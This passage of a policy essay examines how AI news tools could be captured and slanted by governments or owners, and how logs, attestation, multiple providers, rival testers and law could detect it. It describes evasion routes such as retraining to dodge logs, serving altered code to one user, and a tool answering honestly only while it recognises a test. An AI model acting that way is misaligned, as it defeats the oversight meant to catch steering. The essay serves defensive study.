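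Changes to weights and complex software are harder to follow. Readers can't tell from a new hash what changed, and most changes will be routine. NCC Group's review of a single WhatsApp feature took 115 person-days. Few organisations could repeat that for every update, so most updates would get only automatic tests.

The app that checks the attestation is another weak point. The operator usually writes it, and a captured operator could release an update that skips the check. The danger is greater on a website, because the server sends the browser new code at each visit and could send altered code to just one person. An app from an independent developer could do the checking instead. The operator could also log every version of its own app, so that researchers can look for any that skip the check.

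Secure hardware has had flaws, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes weaknesses in how WhatsApp's system verified its servers. Requiring chips from two manufacturers reduces this risk. Auditors who have the model's weights can also replay a random sample of answers on ordinary computers, which would reveal a substituted model even if the attestation was forged.

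Logs and attestation offer some protection even against a government that orders a change and forbids the operator to disclose it. The operator can either log a new prompt, which lets the public read it, or run it unlogged, in which case the measurement no longer matches the log and users' apps won't connect. The government's best option may be to have the operator retrain the model, since the log would then show only a new hash.

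## The case for several independent providers

Comparing a news tool with one that somebody else runs might reveal what a new version leaves out. A public log can't show this, although it can show when the tool's weights changed. If a railway company captures one news service during a strike and makes it omit the union's side, the other services will still report that side, and anyone who reads a summary from each can see the difference.

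People can compare tools without access to their weights, prompts or records, so comparison works on closed models, and a captured operator can't prevent it by refusing to cooperate. Comparison also makes capture harder, because a captor who wants to hide something from people who compare sources has to control every source they use.

### What it costs to silence every outlet

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how much a politician must offer newspapers and television stations to keep a story quiet. In the model, the politician has governed badly, and *n* outlets all hold the same proof of it. The politician privately offers each outlet a reward for silence, such as a bribe or a regulation that helps another of the owner's businesses. Outlets that publish the story share an audience worth *a* in revenue, and staying in office is worth *r* to the politician.

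If every outlet published, each would earn only *a*/*n*, so a reward of that size might seem enough to buy one outlet's silence. But an outlet that expects the others to keep quiet could break the story alone and earn the whole of *a*. The politician therefore has to pay each outlet as if it were the only one with the story. Rewards also lose value on the way, since the politician has to disguise them or deliver them indirectly. If it costs τ dollars to give an outlet one dollar of benefit, then:

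price of silence = *n* × τ × *a*

The politician pays if the total comes to no more than *r*. Otherwise the politician pays nobody, because a single honest outlet would make the other payments useless. Suppose the audience is worth $10 million, τ is 2 and staying in office is worth $100 million. Silencing each outlet then costs $20 million, so the politician would pay to silence five outlets but not six.

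The value of τ depends on who owns the outlets. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state media. They also expect it to be low for owners with many other businesses, because a government has more ways to do those owners a favour. This is worrying for AI because companies such as Google and Microsoft run popular chatbots alongside many other products that governments buy or regulate.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. Across 88 countries, heads of government had been in office an average of 10.8 years where the five largest newspaper outlets held more than 75% of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn that this doesn't establish that concentration keeps leaders in power, and long-serving leaders may well have produced the concentrated press instead.

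Two of the model's assumptions fit AI tools poorly. The first is that outlets can suppress news but can't invent it. A chatbot can state a false casualty figure as fluently as a true one, so a captor may not need to silence the honest tools if it can leave the public unsure whom to believe. The second is that one honest outlet informs every voter. Unlike a newspaper's scoop, a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked, so users of the captured tool learn nothing from the honest ones unless someone compares the answers.

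In an extension of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, only the high-quality ones get captured. Suppressing easy scandals costs too much because many outlets find them, but only the best few find the difficult ones. Likewise, if only three AI tools are good enough to spot a misleading figure in a 400-page budget, a captor who wants to protect that figure needs to capture only those three.

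### Four providers and one shared cause

Having several providers protects much less against capture if a single event could capture them all. Suppose four providers each have a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that all four are captured is 0.1 to the power 4, or one in 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance of an event that captures all of them together, the chance of total capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5%, which is about 500 times higher.

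| Providers | All captured, if captures are independent | All captured, with a 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The 10% and 5% figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Adding providers beyond the second or third hardly reduces the risk, while halving the chance of a shared cause would nearly halve it.

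More providers also mean more targets. With four independent providers, there is a 34% chance that a captor controls at least one, and someone who uses only that one is no safer than before.

Government pressure on the whole industry is the most obvious shared cause, and a later section discusses it. There are also technical causes. Two apps may run the same model under different names. Open weights increase the number of providers by letting newcomers start news services cheaply, but ten services built on one model share any slant its developer gave it. Developers also train models on the outputs or judgements of other models. For example, the Apertus team had Alibaba's Qwen grade the answers used to train the Swiss model to handle controversial questions. The tools also all search the same web.

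### How different the models really are

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

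Two models in that study, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a user who consulted both would have thought they were getting an independent second opinion.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking whether a source supports a claim. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

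effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

For *k* = 9, the models are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine equally accurate but independent judges. Some of these "errors" are defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as correct.

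Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the risk that every model fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But this is the pattern we would expect if the failures had a shared cause, and asking more models does not help on such questions.

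These studies measured unintentional errors, but the correlation between tools also helps in detecting capture. If untampered tools tend to give the same answer, right or wrong, a tool whose operator has altered its answers will stand out. Comparing similar models is therefore a poor way to confirm that a claim is true but a fairly good way to detect that one of them has changed. It doesn't help against a slant that all of them inherited from the same training text.

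### What election chatbots read in 2026

The models' sources varied much more than their errors would suggest, at least in the American midterm elections. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, a study for the research newsletter Free Systems, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the vote. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with what each model searched for, read and cited. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when given the same question on the same day.

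The models differed first in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mainly for positions and rarely for polls, while Grok searched for nearly everything. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. The news outlet each model cited most also differed: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

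A captor who bought one of these outlets would therefore have influenced mainly one model. The models may be less independent than the 10% figure suggests, though, because Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles and two different links can lead to the same report. The variety also makes some tampering harder to notice, because when honest tools share so few sources, one that never cites a particular news agency doesn't stand out.

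#### Sites built to be cited

Several investigations that autumn found the same weak sources in competing products. The rating company NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with questions on subjects recently covered by 12 partisan websites posing as local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from the analysts' Politico article. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

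NewsGuard chose subjects the sites had written about, so ordinary election questions would probably lead chatbots to those sites less often. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) adds that NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays source ratings inside chatbots, so it profits from concern about the problem. Still, all seven products had the weakness to some degree. Copilot and Perplexity both scored 54.2%, so a voter who switched from one to the other would have gained nothing on this measure.

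One person's website can influence the answers of several providers' chatbots. Ben Torres Ezrick built the Ballot Brief, a collection of AI-written profiles of candidates, partly for chatbots to read. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to the Washington Post's election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but by the Post's second round of tests it was often linking to the Ballot Brief too, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Anyone who saw the same fact in all three chatbots might have mistaken a single profile for three independent sources.

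A hostile government can mislead several providers' tools at once. In October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that both Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Neither company had been captured, but a voter who checked one tool against the other could still have believed the story.

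In another case, comparing products would have worked. NPR found ten sites made to look like local newspapers, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. In a test summarised in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of the total. Google's products avoided promoting the sites (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026). A voter in Kalamazoo who asked ChatGPT and a Google product the same question would have had a reason to look up the Beacon.

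Search engines also have trouble with bad sources, sometimes more than chatbots do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, though both cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at similar rates.

### Ways to use more than one model

The simplest design sends a question to several tools and shows the answers side by side. People on X already do a version of this when they tag both Grok and Perplexity's bot under the same post. A dedicated service could break each answer into separate claims and highlight those that only one tool makes or that one tool contradicts. Each tool would have to answer without seeing the others' replies, since it might otherwise copy them. Using several tools multiplies the cost, which hardly matters for a news summary but does for a forecast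 that costs $8. Users would also have to trust whoever runs the comparison page, unless each provider signs its answers so anyone can check that the page copied them accurately.

#### A second model as checker

A cheaper design has a second model check the first and alerts the user only when it objects. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what such a checker will miss. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

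shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%, and the weaker model would catch 90% of the false claims that the better one accepts. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' answers. At that correlation, both would accept about 2.1% of false claims, and the weaker model would catch only 57% of those the better one accepts.

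Choosing a checker from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models by reading their internal activity. With one reading method, mixed-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims and same-family pairs 9.8%. With another, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. In one comparison of the models' written answers, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The 15 models were all open-weight and some were very small, so the best current models would presumably do better. It therefore makes sense to choose the most accurate checker available for catching honest errors, but a checker from another company is still worth having as protection against capture, because whoever captures one company doesn't automatically control the other.

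The same study describes a test that needs no answer key. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. The test can reveal confusion, but it would rarely reveal steering, since a tool trained to favour a ministry's casualty figures would accept them and reject the alternatives quite consistently.

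A checker should also run its own searches. If it reads only the documents the first model selected, it can detect a misquotation but not the omission of a news agency.

#### Swapping one part at a time

In the third design, the user keeps one interface and chooses which company's model works behind it, which makes switching easy. If the interface lets users change the model and the search engine separately, investigators can also use it to trace the source of an omission. They can give four models the same six articles about a strike, and if only one omits the union's demands, the cause is probably that model or its instructions. They can then keep the model fixed and change the search engine. If the union's statement disappears only with one company's search, the cause is in retrieval.

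An interface that offers several models can be another shared cause of error. Its operator writes the system prompt and usually controls the search, so a captor who takes over the interface can steer the answers of every model it offers.

### How much disagreement should raise suspicion

Chatbots make so many mistakes that an alert triggered by any difference between two complete answers would go off most of the time. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). If two tools each erred at that rate independently, at least one would be wrong on 59% of questions.

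Direct contradictions on a single claim are rarer and therefore more informative. Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated in 2025. Suppose that a steered tool would contradict an honest one on 40% of claims about the subject its captor cares about, and that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of steering. One contradiction should raise that estimate to about 25%. On questions with an official answer, such as who is on a ballot, honest tools might contradict each other only 1% of the time, and the same calculation gives 82%. (The 40%, the 10% and the 1% are guesses.)

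The warning sign is a rise in disagreement above the normal rate for the same tools on similar questions, rather than any particular rate. If the normal rate is 13.6%, then 100 questions about the rail strike should produce about 14 contradictions. Twenty or so could easily be chance, but 24 or more should prompt somebody to check the logs, because chance alone would produce that many in well under 1% of such tests, provided the questions are reasonably independent of one another.

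If there are only two tools and they start to contradict each other more often, nobody can tell which one changed. Four tools can be compared in six pairs. If a captor controls one tool, contradictions should increase in the three pairs that include it and stay the same in the other three. A tool that has always differed from the rest may just have unusual sources, as Claude did with its polls, so a sudden change is better evidence of capture than a steady difference.

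A sudden drop in disagreement also deserves attention. If tools that normally contradict each other on one claim in seven give identical answers to 100 questions about a war, the facts may have become clear. But if the change comes a week after a government warned all the providers, it may be the only outward sign that the warning affected their answers.

### Choosing the tool that flatters

Critics of plurality argue that people will pick the provider that confirms what they already believe rather than compare several, and that a captor could buy a tool with a loyal partisan audience that rarely looks elsewhere. Several participants at a Hoover Institution meeting in March 2025 expected a market of models with different political values, and suggested that companies publish each model's measured slant on a menu (a later section covers how to measure slant). They accepted that such a market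 could create echo chambers, but preferred it to a few companies imposing one set of beliefs on everyone.

That reply is sound with respect to capture. If there are several providers, a journalist or a suspicious user can compare two tools, which they couldn't do if the only provider had a lean imposed on it.

Some evidence also suggests that people want less flattery than the critics assume. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a survey in which Americans rated models' answers to contentious political questions. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest marks to answers scored as unslanted, though each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did. But rating single answers in a survey is different from choosing an app to use every day, and people may find a tool that agrees with them more pleasant to use.

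However, respondents to the same survey thought that every major model available in late summer 2025 except Gemini leaned noticeably left. They rated Grok furthest left, despite its owner's stated aims. Users who switched between these models to escape a lean would mostly have found the same one again. An individual researcher can at least build an alternative. David Rozado, an academic in New Zealand, told the Hoover meeting about three models he had developed, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one meant to give centrist answers.

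## The case for testing by the operator's rivals

When two chatbots give different accounts of a strike, somebody still has to notice, work out which one is slanted and convince people who would rather not believe it. An auditor paid by the operator has little reason to look hard, because auditors who embarrass their clients tend to lose them. Rivals have a strong reason to check the tool closely. For example, a union that distrusts the railway company's news tool will read hundreds of dull summaries, and its members know the dispute well enough to notice when one leaves out the company's last pay offer.

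The same motive makes the union's findings easy to dismiss. Advocates therefore want testers from opposing sides to examine the same tool, and they give most weight to findings that both sides report.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a tool favours the railway company. The union's testers would report such a slant 90% of the time if it existed and 50% of the time if it didn't, so their report raises the estimate only to about 17%. The employers' federation gains from the slant, so it would report it only 40% of the time if it existed, but also only 2% of the time if it didn't. If both teams report it, the estimate rises to 80%. The union's silence is informative too. If its testers search and find nothing, the estimate falls to about 2%. (All these rates are invented, and the sum assumes that neither team influences the other.)

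### One tool for everyone, or one for each side

Lukas Finnveden's essay for Forethought, mentioned in the first section, left open whether opposed institutions would all examine one tool or each train its own. With a shared tool, a conservative reader would not have to trust a progressive university's verdict, because a conservative institute would have checked the same model. Sharing one tool is cheaper than training several, but testers need the operator's cooperation to do anything beyond asking the tool questions.

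If each side trains its own AI, no operator has to give outsiders access to its system, and a captor would have to corrupt every side's model. But training a model from scratch is expensive, so most groups would probably retrain an existing open one. If both sides started from the same model, any slant in it would look like agreement between them. Agreement is strong evidence only if the teams chose their data and methods separately. Where the models disagree, both sides at least learn which answers depend on who did the training.

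Finnveden also thought that people are more willing to support a strong method for finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs. Once they learn it contradicts them, they may turn against it. The two sides should therefore agree on the rules of a test before either sees a result.

### Vote counts and joint experiments

Elections have long used observers from rival sides. At a British count, each candidate appoints agents who watch the staff sort and count the ballots. An agent can query a doubtful ballot, and the returning officer, who runs the count, decides whether it is valid. If the officer rejects a ballot over an agent's objection, they mark it "rejection objected to" so that a court can look at it later. The losing side finds it harder to allege fraud when its own people watched the count.

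A group may still reject test results even when its own testers took part. Observers from both parties watched vote counts across the United States in 2020, and many supporters of the losing candidate rejected the result anyway. Election observers also have an easier job than AI testers, because they can see the whole process and the marks on ballots are usually clear.

Adversarial collaboration in science is a closer match. Researchers who disagree run a study together and agree beforehand on how to interpret it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had published data in which happiness stopped rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had published data in which it kept rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they reported that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among the unhappiest fifth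 or so, which neither had reported on his own.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose a union and an employers' federation agree to test a popular news tool. The operator gives both teams the same number of queries and the same technical access, so if one team can inspect the weights, the other can too. Otherwise a captured operator could give better access to whichever team it expected to be gentler.

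The allowance has to be large because answers to the same prompt vary at random. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, advise repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. A team that asks 200 questions 20 times each needs 4,000 answers.

Each team writes its questions in secret and chooses a scoring method. Before sending the questions, it publishes a commitment to both (a hash of the kind described in the section on logs). Because the questions are secret, the operator can't prepare for them. The commitment lets others check that the team didn't drop questions on which the tool did well or switch to a scoring method that gave the result it wanted. In later rounds, the team can repeat some old questions to measure change and add new ones that the operator hasn't studied.

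#### Asking as an ordinary user

The teams should send their questions through the public product. Many researchers use developer access instead because it is easier to automate, but the answers can differ. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). The developer versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine sets of questions about general ability, social bias, flattery and factual knowledge. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the settings did not reliably close the gap.

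None of those questions measured slant in the news, but if the two versions differ on school mathematics and general knowledge, finding no slant in one is weak evidence that the other has none. Testing the public product is slow. Wang and colleagues used a fresh browser for every trial and sent no more than 150 queries in three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' defences against bots. At that pace, 4,000 answers take 80 hours.

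New accounts also have a weakness, as they have no history for the tool to adapt to, so researchers at Princeton recruited real users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension in the last four days before the midterms. The extension put political questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which setting had produced it.

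With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small, the results are preliminary, and the cause may simply be a model adapting to its user. Only two of the 576 answers to people who asked how to vote endorsed a candidate. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A team that used only new accounts would have missed this slant, and would also miss an operator who slanted answers only for voters with a certain history.

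#### Planted slants

A report of no slant is hard to interpret unless readers know how accurate the testers are. To measure that accuracy, an independent referee could have the operator prepare 40 versions of the tool, 20 with a known slant and 20 unaltered, and give them to the teams in random order. If a team catches 14 of the 20 slanted versions, its detection rate is 70%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it also flags three of the unaltered versions, its false alarm rate is about 15%. Readers can then replace the invented rates in the opening example with measured ones.

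The auditing experiments described earlier planted hidden objectives in much the same way. If an operator refuses to build slanted versions of its own product, the referee could instead alter some of the collected answers, for instance by deleting the union's main demand from 20 summaries. This is much cheaper, but it measures only whether the testers recognise a slanted answer when they read one, not whether their questions would have prompted one.

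#### Publishing everything

Afterwards, both teams publish every question and answer, including the thousands that revealed no problem, along with the operator's signed receipts if it issues them. Anyone can then check whether a shocking summary was typical or the worst of 20 attempts. In the Princeton study, participants read each answer before sharing it and could hide any part of it. A test that used real people's accounts would need the same protection.

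The teams will agree on some of the flagged answers and argue about the rest. Before the test begins, they should choose a rule for handling the disputed answers.

### Bridging: a rule for settling disputes

X has publicly used such a rule for years. Users of its Community Notes system write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. In a test run by the operator's rivals, a panel of raters could judge claims such as "this summary leaves out the union's main demand" in the same way.

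Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who mostly worked at Twitter, as X was then called, set out the method under the system's original name. The software tries to predict the rating that each user *u* gives each note *n*, counting helpful as 1 and not helpful as 0:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is the note's viewpoint. The predicted rating rises if the two viewpoints have the same sign and falls if their signs differ. The last term, *i*ₙ, is the note's own helpfulness. It captures the remaining support and determines the note's status. The software infers raters' viewpoints from the pattern of their past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right.

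Suppose 110 people rate each of two notes, and 100 of them call each note helpful. The first note's 100 supporters all have viewpoint +1, and its 10 critics all have viewpoint −1. If μ is 0.4 and the raters are equally lenient, the formula fits these ratings perfectly with *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.1. The supporters' predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1, and the critics' is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The second note has 50 supporters and five critics on each side. Viewpoint doesn't predict its ratings, so *f*ₙ is 0 and *i*ₙ is about 0.51. X requires *i*ₙ to be at least 0.40, so only the second note passes. Both would have passed under an earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful.

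The software chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ and the two *i* terms is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. The software therefore attributes as much support as it can to shared viewpoints, and only the rest to the note itself.

X publishes both the code and the ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can recompute the result for any note. They could therefore discover it if X secretly overruled the raters on a note about its owner. Meta and TikTok have copied the method, but neither gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

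#### How well bridging works

The notes that pass are mostly good. In a survey experiment with Twitter users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier wave, Democrats rated notes chosen by bridging about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent researchers who checked notes on COVID-19 and vaccines judged 97% of them entirely accurate.

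The weakness is how much never appears. X shows only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. Part of the reason is that the penalty pulls the score of any note with few ratings toward zero:

*i*ₙ = average remaining support × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

In this formula, *k* is the number of ratings. A note with average remaining support of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, however consistent those ratings are. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring method and found that about a third of the waiting notes that met every other condition would have passed with enough further ratings of the same kind.

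Raters who act in bad faith are a bigger problem. Truong and colleagues ran X's public code on simulated ratings. With realistic numbers of ratings per note, the code held back more than 40% of the helpful notes even when every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of those notes, even though the bad raters had not coordinated. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes in its own version and considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

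A test panel could avoid some of this. The organisers could choose raters by lottery instead of accepting volunteers, and have them all rate every disputed answer. They could also adapt a rule that Laprevotte proposes for X, which would publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on every measure, as the evidence for a set number of notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule reproduced 75.4% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. In a rival test, a similar rule would stop the panel from demanding more proof against a tool it likes than it had accepted against one it dislikes.

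Bridging measures whether opposing sides agree on a finding, not whether it is true. Voters on one side may never endorse a finding of real slant in their favour. The organisers should therefore publish unresolved findings as disputed rather than drop them.

#### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X's parent company, SpaceXAI, report that the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed. It used only 22% of the raters' effort, partly because it deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor.

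Researchers at MIT tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X still showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, probably because the AI notes tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings.

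These results suggest that an AI could draft the findings in a rival test, and that both sides would often accept its wording. They also show how an operator can gain influence over a system that its critics control. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had only AI-written notes. X's AI writer runs on Grok models, some of which the company trained to write notes that raters like. If somebody captured the company and made the writer overlook misleading posts by the company's owner, human contributors would have to notice the missing notes and write them. They would have some help, because the company has published the writer's code and prompts and subjects it to the same limits as everyone else's AI writers.

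### Who tests chatbots now

Universities did much of the testing before the 2026 midterms. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes MIT's LLM Election Observatory, led by professors Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. Every few days, the team put a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and tracked how the answers varied with the user's location, party and identity. MIT researchers had run a similar study in 2024, collecting more than 16 million responses from 12 models to more than 12,000 prompts over four months (MIT CSAIL, *Peering inside political AI*). The Princeton group cites the Observatory as an example of an audit that doesn't reflect how people use chatbots, and says such audits typically rely on developer access.

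AI Watchman, a University of Pennsylvania project, asks AI models about hundreds of topics every week. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to normal a week later. They say that such data can't prove the cause. But without weekly records, the change would have gone unnoticed.

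Others work outside universities or publish faster than academics usually do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) collected 2,400 answers to election questions tailored to ten states. Forum AI's study, cited earlier for its count of factual errors, used more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg Government, it also found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Free Systems, the Stanford lab behind the study of what chatbots read before the midterms, publishes new research every week. Its founder, Andrew Hall, says in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) that AI companies change their products too quickly for researchers to wait.

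None of these projects pairs testers from opposing camps, so the full proposal remains untried. But the groups have methods that a union or a political party could copy.

#### Access and protection

Most of these testers use accounts that anybody can open, or pay the market price for developer access, and the operator can close an account or limit its queries. Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies to also take legal action to discourage research, as some social media companies have done. They want legislators to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from being sued for good-faith auditing, and universities to be ready to defend their researchers. Until such laws exist, a small union that publishes an embarrassing finding risks a lawsuit that a large company can easily afford to bring.

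A public contract, signed before the test, could fill part of the gap by committing the operator not to sue the testers, close their accounts or demand a veto over their report. An operator captured later might break the contract, but doing so would warn the public. Testers can also reduce the risk themselves. Forethought suggests that people who rate the reliability of public figures should use a highly transparent method and make clear that they are only reporting its results.

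### False alarms, blind spots and captured testers

Critics of rival testing fear that testers will "work the refs", as sports coaches sometimes do when they complain about every decision in the hope that the referee will go easier on them next time. If a party's testers allege bias every week, the operator may soften its answers about that party to stop the complaints, and the testing would then introduce a slant in the party's favour.

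Rivals may also make mistaken complaints in good faith. Hall told Gilson about a study in which AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to every user who expressed left-of-centre views. A rival party could have published those transcripts as proof of capture. Hall attributed the recommendations to Japan's major news outlets blocking AI models from their content, while the Communist Party's newspaper left its full archive open. Testers should therefore report a slant without claiming that anyone introduced it on purpose, unless they also have records of a deliberate change.

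The protocol discourages baseless complaints by making public each team's false alarm rate and the answers behind each accusation. The operator can also promise to change nothing in response to a complaint until the panel upholds it. These measures only partly solve the problem, because an anxious company may give in before the panel meets. It may also treat equal numbers of complaints from both sides as proof of fairness, even when one side is right more often.

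Opponents can also share an interest. The union and the railway company would both welcome a larger government subsidy for trains, so neither team would complain about a tool that exaggerated the benefits. Adding teams with other interests, such as a taxpayers' group or a bus company, would help. The referee could also plant slants that favour both teams, and if neither reports them, readers will know not to rely on these teams to catch that kind of slant. Teams that use the same AI model to score answers may also share its blind spots, so each team should choose its own model and have people check a sample of the scores.

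An operator that recognises a test can give honest answers until the test ends, which is another reason for rivals to use ordinary accounts and to keep testing.

A captor might also take over a tester, or set up a fake opponent that asks easy questions. Planted slants would expose a lazy team, but a team whose captor had told it which real slant to ignore could catch all the planted ones and still not report the real one. The best protection is to let several groups on each side take part and to accept newcomers. A second union that doubts the first can see which subjects the first union's published questions avoid, and ask about those.

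## The case for legal duties on the operator

A contract protects testers only if the operator signs it, and an operator with something to hide probably won't. Published weights, logs and attestation also depend on the operator's cooperation. Only the law can compel disclosure from an operator that refuses. A court can demand the company's internal records, and executives who falsify them risk prosecution.

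The law can also make steering unprofitable. Suppose a captor expects to gain $50 million by slanting a tool's answers and has a 5% chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. If logs and outside tests raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $100 million is enough. These figures are invented, and a captor who wants to win an election may not care about the money. Legal penalties therefore depend on evidence from technical measures such as logs and outside tests, which the law must require when the operator won't cooperate.

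### The FTC's theory of deception

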